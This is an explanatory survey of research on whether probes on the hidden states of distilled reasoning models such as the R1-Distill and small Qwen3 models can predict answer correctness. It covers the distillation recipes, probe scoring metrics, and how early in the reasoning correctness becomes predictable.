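# Do distilled reasoning models encode whether they will be right before they answer?

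## Distilled reasoning models, hidden states and probes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, training a small model (the student) on text produced by a stronger reasoning model (the teacher). The question here is whether the student's internal activations indicate, before the answer appears, that the answer will be right or wrong.

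Distilled reasoning models do encode, in a limited sense, whether they will be right before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied five distilled models released by DeepSeek. They found that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can predict better than chance whether the model's answers are correct. Some of this predictive power is present before the model states the answer. It is much less clear what the predictions rest on. A probe can score well because it detects how hard the question is, or because a careful reader could already tell the outcome from the written reasoning, and neither would amount to self-knowledge. Most of the evidence also comes from open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, since a probe needs activations that outsiders cannot get from a closed model.

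### The distillation recipes

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, the R1-Distill models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the large model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. On reasoning problems, the reward depended on the final answer, the format and, in the later stages, keeping to one language, but not on the quality of the intermediate steps.

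This process produced long reasoning traces. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor trained by reinforcement learning alone, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. On a set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Trace length is therefore a clue to a question's difficulty, and anyone can measure it without looking inside the model.

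The students were trained only with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict each next token of a given text, and not with reinforcement learning. For the reasoning part of the training set, Guo and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from a checkpoint taken midway through DeepSeek-R1's training, after the first of its two reinforcement learning stages. They kept only the correct responses, about 600,000 in all, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. The full set has 804,745 samples, of which 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code, and the average mathematics sample is about 6,100 tokens long. Each student went through the data two or three times.

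| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 |

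The scores, from Guo and colleagues, are average accuracies on two mathematics benchmarks. They matter for probing because a probe learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gets fewer than 30 of the 500 MATH-500 problems wrong in an average run, so a probe for that model has few failures to learn from. AIME, an American high-school competition, gives a more even mix of right and wrong answers but has only 30 problems a year.

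The R1-Distill students received no feedback on their own attempts. If a student's activations separate its right answers from its wrong ones, that separation must come from the starting model or from imitating the teacher's traces. Imitation is a plausible source because the traces were filtered by their final answers, so those that were kept can still include mistakes that the teacher later corrected.

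Distillation is now the usual way to make small reasoning models because it gives better performance, according to Tsatsos (2026) in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B by large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled version of the same model. The two methods also seem to change a model's activations by very different amounts. Tsatsos compared activations before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Distillation lowered the similarity to between 0.79 and 0.96, while the reinforcement learning checkpoints available for the same starting models stayed at 0.9998 or higher. This was a preliminary check on a handful of models, but it is a good reason not to assume that findings about distilled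 models apply to models trained by reinforcement learning, or the reverse.

The small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which appear in many probe studies, are distilled even though their names do not include the word "distilled". The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, lists the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models and the 30B-A3B model as products of strong-to-weak distillation, which has two phases. In the first phase, the student trains on text from its teachers, much as the R1-Distill models did. In the second, the student writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also describes Qwen3-8B as a distilled model that skipped every reinforcement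 learning stage, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the lightweight models of a later generation that also handles images.

Studies of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B therefore also concern distilled models, though these were trained differently. R1-Distill students were trained only on finished traces with correct answers. The small Qwen3 models were also trained on their own text, including mistakes, and on the teacher's full probability distribution at each token, which contains some information about the teacher's uncertainty. Whether this difference changes the correctness signal has to be tested, and pooling the two groups would hide any such effect. Qwen3-32B is not listed as a distilled model.

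### Hidden states and linear probes

All these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, which becomes the input to the next layer. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a trace of 8,000 tokens produces 288,000 hidden states, and researchers have to choose which ones to read.

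These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state depends only on the text up to and including its own token. A probe applied at token 500 of a trace therefore uses no information from later tokens, which makes early prediction a meaningful test.

The simplest probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single offset. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as an estimated probability that the answer is right. To find w and b, researchers collect hidden states from many attempts, label each with y = 1 if the answer turned out right and y = 0 if it turned out wrong, and then minimise the average of

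−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which grows large when the probe is confidently wrong. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. Geometrically, w marks a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

Some studies use a small neural network instead of a linear probe. The network may score higher, but its result is harder to interpret because a flexible enough network could partly judge the answer itself. A linear probe can do little of this, so if it succeeds, the hidden state already contained the information in a simple form.

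Even so, a linear probe finds whatever separates the two groups of labels, which may not be what the researcher meant to detect. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests rather than correct answers, and compared them with classifiers that used only the prompt's text. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC (explained below) was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a second test set, the lead was as small as 0.03 for one of the models. This kind of comparison, called a text baseline, is at least as important when probing for correctness, because a reasoning trace contains thousands of words of evidence about how the attempt is going. A probe can also memorise its training examples. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, it can fit almost any labels, so only its performance on questions outside its training set counts.

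### Three ways to score a probe

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when most of the model's answers are right. If a model gets 94% of its answers right, a probe that outputs "right" every time is 94% accurate but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers mostly report three other numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

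Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Researchers sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where group k holds n_k of the N predictions. Lower is better.

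The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p_i and the outcome y_i, (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)². It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. A probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and a probe assigns 0.8 to every one. The confidence is 0.8 and the accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.2. The Brier score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28, slightly worse than always outputting 0.5. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Two other probes on the same ten answers show how far the measures can come apart:

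| Scores for the ten answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for the six right, 0.8 for the four wrong | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The probe that always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe in the bottom row separates them perfectly, even though its probabilities are badly off. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence for a correctness signal, because a probe can achieve it by learning the model's overall success rate. AUROC is used to test whether the signal exists, and ECE to test whether the probabilities can be used as they stand, for example to stop the reasoning once p passes 0.9.

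### Where in the response to read

"Before the answer" can refer to different moments, and researchers often treat them as the same. Guo and colleagues print a sample trace that shows the differences. The problem is to find the only positive integer n for which a certain minimum is also an integer. In the trace, the model finds that the minimum is √(n⁴ + 289), factors 289, gets n = 12, checks that this gives exactly 145, and states 12 as the final answer. It then ends its reasoning and writes a tidy solution, which reaches 12 again.

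A probe can read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model starts reasoning. This state reflects only the problem, so if the model attempts the problem 30 times, all 30 attempts get the same score, even if half of them fail. Such a probe can at best estimate how often the model succeeds on the question. Its within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong attempts at the same question, is therefore always 0.5.

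Probing the model during its reasoning but before any answer has appeared, for example when the trace has reached √(n⁴ + 289) but no value of n, is a stronger test. Attempts at the same question have diverged by then, so a probe could in principle distinguish those likely to succeed from those likely to fail. But a mathematician reading the trace could do the same, since a mistake in the derivation would be visible in the text.

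A probe that reads the hidden state right after "n = 12" is checking an intermediate answer rather than forecasting whether one will be right. Someone who can solve the problem could do the same check from the text alone. Most of the readings by Zhang and colleagues are of this type. They also take readings partway towards an intermediate answer, but a trace often contains several intermediate answers, so these readings may still come after an earlier one.

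The last option is to probe between the end of the reasoning and the final answer. By then, the sample trace already contains the number 12 and a check that it works, so a prediction made here comes before the final answer only in a formal sense. It may be very useful to someone deciding whether to trust the response, but a high score is little evidence of foresight. An AUROC of 0.8 would be much more surprising at the end of the question than at the end of the reasoning.

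### Research before 2025

Before distilled reasoning models existed, researchers had already trained language models to predict their own correctness and trained classifiers to detect truth from hidden states. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question, used the share of right ones as the target, and read the prediction at the question's last token. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, rather than training a probe on a fixed model. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions, but only 0.624 on grade-school mathematics problems when trained on trivia alone. Kadavath and colleagues also considered whether the model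 might be learning how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model gave higher average scores to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, 0.48 against 0.41 for the other). This was an early test for what later researchers call privileged knowledge, information about a model's own correctness that no outside observer could recover. A year later, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden-layer activations to tell true statements from false ones, including statements the model had generated itself. They report average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, on test sentences of which half were true.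 Their classifier judged finished statements, and the P(IK) predictions came before any work on the problem had begun, so neither study followed hidden states through a long trace in which a model proposes an answer, reconsiders it and tries again.

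## Predicting whether an intermediate answer is right

In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues followed distilled models through long reasoning traces. Each time a trace reached an answer, they tested whether a probe could predict from the hidden state at that point whether the answer was right. They did this partly because reasoning models often keep working after they have found the correct answer, and a reliable probe would let an operator stop them sooner.

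The study used five of the six R1-Distill models (all but the 14B) and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. The problems came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), AIME, and KnowLogic (logic problems that draw on common sense).

### From traces to labelled chunks

The researchers cut each trace into chunks at phrases that usually announce a fresh attempt or a check: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the chunks averaged 615 tokens on MATH and 1,652 on AIME. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the chunks and the correct answer to the problem. Gemini extracted the result at the end of each chunk, if there was one, and marked it right or wrong. Up to 1,000 training problems per dataset produced between 4,181 and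 9,030 labelled chunks for each distilled model. The test chunks came from separate problems. For AIME, the training problems date from 1983 to 2024 and the test problems from 2025.

Some of the labels may be misleading. Gemini's instructions are to take whatever result a chunk reaches at its end and count it as wrong if it differs from the correct final answer. A chunk that stops at a sound partial result, such as a factorisation needed later, could therefore be labelled wrong. If this happened often, a probe could score well by detecting unfinished work, which is much easier than detecting a mistake.

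The researchers also discarded every trace that ran past 30,000 tokens. This removed few MATH problems but many harder ones. It left 25 of the 30 AIME test problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 245 KnowLogic test problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, compared with 320 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Most of the discarded traces were probably failures, since a model usually stops once it settles on an answer. The results therefore cover only traces that finished within the limit, while a monitor in actual use would also have to handle longer ones.

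### The probe and its loss

For each labelled chunk, the probe reads a single vector h, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. Its general form is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

p = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The matrix W₁ condenses the thousands of numbers in h to 16 or 32, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ combines what is left into one score. Training minimises a weighted version of the usual loss:

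−(1/N) Σ [α w y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here w is the ratio of wrong to right chunks in the training data, and α is a scaling factor that the researchers chose by grid search over values from 0.3 to 3. The weighting stops the more common label from dominating. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the training chunks are right, so w is 0.30. With the chosen α of 2, each right chunk counts 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

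This weighting also affects calibration. For a chunk with a true 90% chance of being right, the loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.84 rather than 0.9. The distortion would vanish with α at 3.3 and be much worse with α at 1. The search picked α separately for each model and dataset, so the probes' calibration depends on that choice as well as on the hidden states.

The search could also set the hidden layer's size to zero, which leaves a linear probe. It did so for 13 of the 20 probes on distilled models, including all four for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In those 13 cases, the hidden states held the information in a simple form, and the score owes little to the probe's capacity, a common worry about probes that *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) repeats. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that linear probes in general don't show whether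 the model uses the information. The evidence is less clear for the smallest model, where three of the four selected probes are nonlinear, though still very small, with 16 hidden units. The probe behind the study's best AIME result also has 16 hidden units.

Reading the last layer was convenient, though other layers might work better. The last layer's state feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so at the end of a chunk it probably carries information about whether the model is about to write "wait" or finish, and the probe may partly be detecting that. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that the choice of layer makes little difference. They trained a three-million-parameter transformer from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle with explicit backtracking. The AUROC for the final answer rose in much the same way at every layer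 they probed, including the last, and reached about 0.94 by the end of the trace. A result from such a small model is only weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

### Results on familiar kinds of problem

Zhang and colleagues first tested each probe on new problems from the dataset it was trained on. They summarise the results as AUROC above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B above 0.9 AUROC on AIME. They also report each probe's accuracy and macro F1. F1 combines precision (the share of chunks labelled as correct that are correct) with recall (the share of correct chunks that are labelled as correct). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so a probe that rarely predicts the less common label scores badly.

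| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

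*Accuracy / macro F1 of the probes.*

The accuracies are less impressive than they look because most chunks are right. On GSM8K, 84% of the training chunks from the two largest models are right, so a predictor that always outputs "right" would score about 0.84 if the test chunks are similar. The probes for these models reach 0.89 and 0.91. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the same baseline would score about 0.77, and the probe reaches 0.80. The QwQ-32B probe has an accuracy of 0.83 on GSM8K, but it labels nearly every chunk as "right". It finds 99% of the right chunks, while its macro F1 of 0.49 implies an F1 of about 0.08 on the wrong ones.

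On AIME, by contrast, most intermediate answers are wrong, at least for the smaller models. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B has an accuracy of 0.85, a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.38. These figures imply that only about 12% of the test chunks are right, compared with 35% in training. Always predicting "wrong" would therefore be about 88% accurate, which is better than the probe. Most of the AIME answers that the probe labels right are actually wrong, though it may still rank answers usefully.

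Brier scores need a similar correction. A predictor that always outputs the success rate b gets b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the chunks are right and 0.13 on the GSM8K chunks of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where 84% are right. A Brier score of 0.13 on those chunks is therefore no better than always outputting the success rate, though it would be impressive on a balanced set.

About half of the AIME chunks for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are right, so class imbalance doesn't distort its AUROC above 0.9. But that figure comes from only 104 chunks from 25 problems, on which the probe made nine or ten mistakes. If the chunks were independent, a standard approximation would put the uncertainty at about 0.06 either way. They are far from independent, because when a model never finds the answer to a problem, all its chunks are wrong, and when it finds the answer early, most of the later chunks repeat it.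 The effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 104, and the five hardest cases may be among the discarded traces. The result is encouraging for this model, but it is weak evidence that larger distilled models have a stronger correctness signal. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the largest of the five, has a macro F1 of only 0.73 on AIME.

The claim about calibration is also too strong, since several of the individual ECE values exceed 0.1. Calibration does seem good on MATH, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B reaches an ECE of 0.03, which is consistent with the close similarity between the training and test problems there.

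### Transfer between datasets

A probe that had learnt only patterns specific to one dataset should fail on others, so the researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the rest. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on KnowLogic, barely better than guessing. Results for the other models broadly follow the same pattern, with some surprises.

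| Model | GSM8K → MATH | MATH → GSM8K | MATH → AIME | GSM8K → KnowLogic | MATH → KnowLogic | KnowLogic → MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
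| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

*AUROC of probes trained on the first dataset and tested on the second.*

Among the distilled models, probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH in both directions. Probes trained on KnowLogic also reach 0.83 to 0.89 on MATH for three of these four models, about as well as the GSM8K probes do, so the direction learned from logic problems also separates right from wrong answers in mathematics. Much of the apparent failure to transfer to KnowLogic arises because its answers are hard to judge from the hidden states. Even probes trained on KnowLogic have accuracies of only 0.62 to 0.72 on it.

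Zhang and colleagues also compare each transferred probe with a reference probe trained on the test dataset itself, but these comparisons are unreliable. The reference AUROCs are identical for all five models in the table above: 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, about 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Five different models would not have the same scores to two decimal places on all four datasets, and 0.80 on AIME contradicts the result of over 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Most likely, the researchers copied the values for R1-Distill-Llama-8B into every table. If so, the reported gain of 0.17 when the R1-Distill-Qwen-32B probe moves from GSM8K to AIME is an artefact. The transferred scores don't depend on this error. If the repeated values do belong to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, its AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic is also below the 0.7 in the summary.

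Calibration transfers less well than ranking. The GSM8K probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has an AUROC of 0.98 on AIME, but an ECE of 0.17. The worst case is the KnowLogic probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has an ECE of 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH. A plausible reason is that only 21% of that model's KnowLogic training chunks are right, compared with 64% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH, so the probe underestimates the chance of a correct answer on those two datasets. Anyone using the probabilities would have to recalibrate them for each new kind of problem.

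### The answer is already in the text

All of these scores come from chunks that already end in a written answer, so they measure how well a probe can check an answer rather than how well it can predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right.

An example in *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely such scores can follow the text. The probe estimated the chance that an answer given at that point would match the eventual one, which is slightly different from the chance that it was correct. In a trace about the remainder when a number is divided by 1,000, the score was 0.34 just before any answer appeared. It rose to 0.72 when the answer 63 appeared, fell to 0.48 during a review of the derivation, and rose to 0.99 when a second calculation also gave 63. A person reading the trace would have become more confident at about the same points, and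 for the same reasons.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced nearly seven labelled chunks for each MATH test problem, and many of them must be checks of an answer given in an earlier chunk. A chunk that confirms an earlier result is more likely to be right, and the confirmation is visible in the text. The AUROC also pools chunks from different problems, so a probe can raise its score by telling easy problems from hard ones. The study has no text baseline to measure how well such clues alone predict correctness.

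### Later studies of the same kind

The study closest to a replication is by Wu and colleagues, from May 2025. They trained linear probes on last-layer states of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, averaging the states over all the tokens in a reasoning step instead of using only the last token. To label the data, they cut traces off at various lengths, made the model answer, and used Qwen3-32B to grade the answers. They agree with the earlier study that a linear probe can often extract a model's confidence, but disagree about calibration. Their correctness probe was overconfident on held-out problems from its own dataset and on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They attribute this to problems that the model cannot solve at any trace length.

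The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues measured the error of a stopping rule rather than ECE, and their held-out set had only 50 problems. The traces in their training data also came from DeepSeek-R1, so the probes learnt from the students' hidden states as the students processed their teacher's text. The probes still found a usable signal, which suggests that at least part of it depends on the text itself, regardless of which model wrote it.

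Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested calibration more harshly in *The Zero-Step Thinking*. They applied the original researchers' released MATH probes to R1-Distill-Qwen models before any real reasoning, replacing the trace with a stock sentence saying that the thinking was finished. In some cases the probes could still rank questions by how likely the model was to be right. The AUROC was 0.72 for the 1.5B model on AIME 2025, though that dataset is tiny and the advantage did not carry over to the 7B model. The probabilities were mostly useless. ECE ranged from 0.08 for the 1.5B model on MATH-500 to 0.53 for the 7B model on GPQA Diamond. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the Brier score was no better than that of a constant prediction equal to the model's actual accuracy. The probes had been trained on states that followed a written answer, and here there was none, so this isn't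 a failed replication. It does suggest that the probes depend heavily on an answer being present.

Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, got labels without an outside grader. They interrupted traces at the words "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively", forced the model to answer immediately, and compared its answer with the known solution. Every interruption yields a label, even if the trace has not yet stated a result, and a correct partial result can no longer count as a wrong answer. Their probe is a two-layer network that reads two middle layers and the last one. They trained it on mathematics for three models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and used it unchanged on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. There it cut tokens by up to 70% with modest gains in accuracy. This is better transfer than the KnowLogic results would suggest, but the evidence is indirect. Stopping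 early can save tokens just because most of the remaining reasoning was unnecessary, and these figures don't show how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing text baseline, for two other distilled models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all the steps so far, from layers 23 and 24, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The researchers compared it with a classifier that uses eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace checks itself or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences there are. These features require no understanding of the mathematics. At the end of the trace, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while the text classifier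 reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The difference is statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for counting it as use of information in the hidden states.

Subhnil and colleagues also examined which wrong answers the probe misses. They restarted the 8B model many times from points along each failed trace to identify traces that a single step had made unrecoverable. The probe gave 81% of these a score of at least 0.5, which counts as predicting that they were right. It did the same for 47% of the failed traces that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. A second probe, trained differently on the same layers, scored the unrecoverable traces lower than the others, so the pattern depends on how the probe is trained as well as on the hidden states.

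## How early in the reasoning correctness can be predicted

To predict correctness rather than check a written answer, a probe must be applied before the model writes the answer. Researchers have tried probes at the end of the question, in the first few tokens of the reasoning trace, and at points on the way to an intermediate answer. Probes beat chance at the first two positions, and their scores rise as an answer approaches. But the early scores depend heavily on how hard the question is and, in some studies, on a limit on the model's output length.

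### After the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler than the linear probe described earlier. They averaged the hidden states of the questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference:

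w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along w from the midpoint between the two averages. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction.

The direction learnt from trivia also worked on other factual questions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the only distilled model of the six, its AUROC was 0.74 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on naming the country a city is in, 0.83 on the birth years of notable people and 0.85 on simple sums. On GSM8K word problems it was only 0.55, and no other model scored much above 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on the question's text, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this classifier did better than the direction on trivia (0.79) but much worse on cities (0.66), which suggests that the direction captured something more general than the topics of the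 trivia questions.

The poor result on GSM8K is a failure of transfer, and does not show that the question's hidden state lacks a signal for mathematics. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well, but their directions were mostly orthogonal to one another. The result also has little bearing on long reasoning, because the models in the trivia study were probably answering with little or no working. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B received the same prompts as the ordinary models, with nothing to trigger its usual reasoning, and the six models' accuracies on GSM8K ranged from 11% to 44%. In the traces collected by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's intermediate answers to GSM8K training problems were right.

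*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) trained its probes on mathematics and had the models write out their reasoning. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, neither of which is a distilled reasoning model. For each model and each of three datasets, Afzal and colleagues assembled 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. The model had answered half of them correctly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model that saw only the text.

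| Dataset | Llama probe | BERT, Llama's questions | Mistral probe | BERT, Mistral's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) | 69.1 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |

*Accuracy (%) before the model has written anything.*

The probe is more accurate in all six comparisons, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Afzal and colleagues also report test accuracy for every layer, and if they chose the best layer from those results, the probe's lead is slightly inflated. A weak model can predict most of what the probe can at this stage from the question.

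The closest test of a distilled model on its usual kind of task comes from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, including the marker that opens the reasoning, to predict whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would solve a programming problem in at least one of five attempts. The AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a classifier that used only word frequencies in the problem statement. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is not a distilled reasoning model, the probe clearly outperformed the text classifier on mathematics, at 0.84 against 0.64. The one result for a distilled model therefore gives no evidence that its hidden states predict success better than the question's text, although it covers a single model and 341 test problems.

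### After a few tokens

Correctness seems to be predictable almost as soon as the reasoning starts. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, which is distilled, though by a different recipe from the R1-Distill models. The study used 1,500 problems from MATH, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. At each of ten points, from token 4 to token 512, David pooled the last layer's hidden states over the four most recent tokens, compressed them to at most 128 numbers and trained a linear probe on them. A baseline that combined the length so far with the model's uncertainty about its next token reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at token 8.

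Much of the 0.84 AUROC comes from mixing easy and hard problems. Qwen3-8B got 85.1% of the easy half right and 32.1% of the hard half. A predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77, counting each tie as 0.5. If it predicted "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one, its accuracy would be 76.5%, compared with 76% for the probe at token 4.

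The probe predicted correctness even within each half of this split, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the easy half and 0.72 on the hard half. Difficulty may still explain some of this, because each half mixes two difficulty levels and problems within a level also vary. The test sets were also small. If the test set had the same make-up as the full dataset, its easy half contained only about 22 wrong answers, which leaves the 0.77 uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way.

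The four tokens of reasoning also probably contributed little, since they are barely enough for a stock opening phrase. David used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each problem has only one trace, and the question alone determines it. Predicting correctness at token 4 is therefore, in effect, predicting it from the question slightly later. David interprets the result as an internal self-assessment that emerges within a few tokens. An estimate of the problem's difficulty, formed while the model was processing the question, would explain most of the result equally well.

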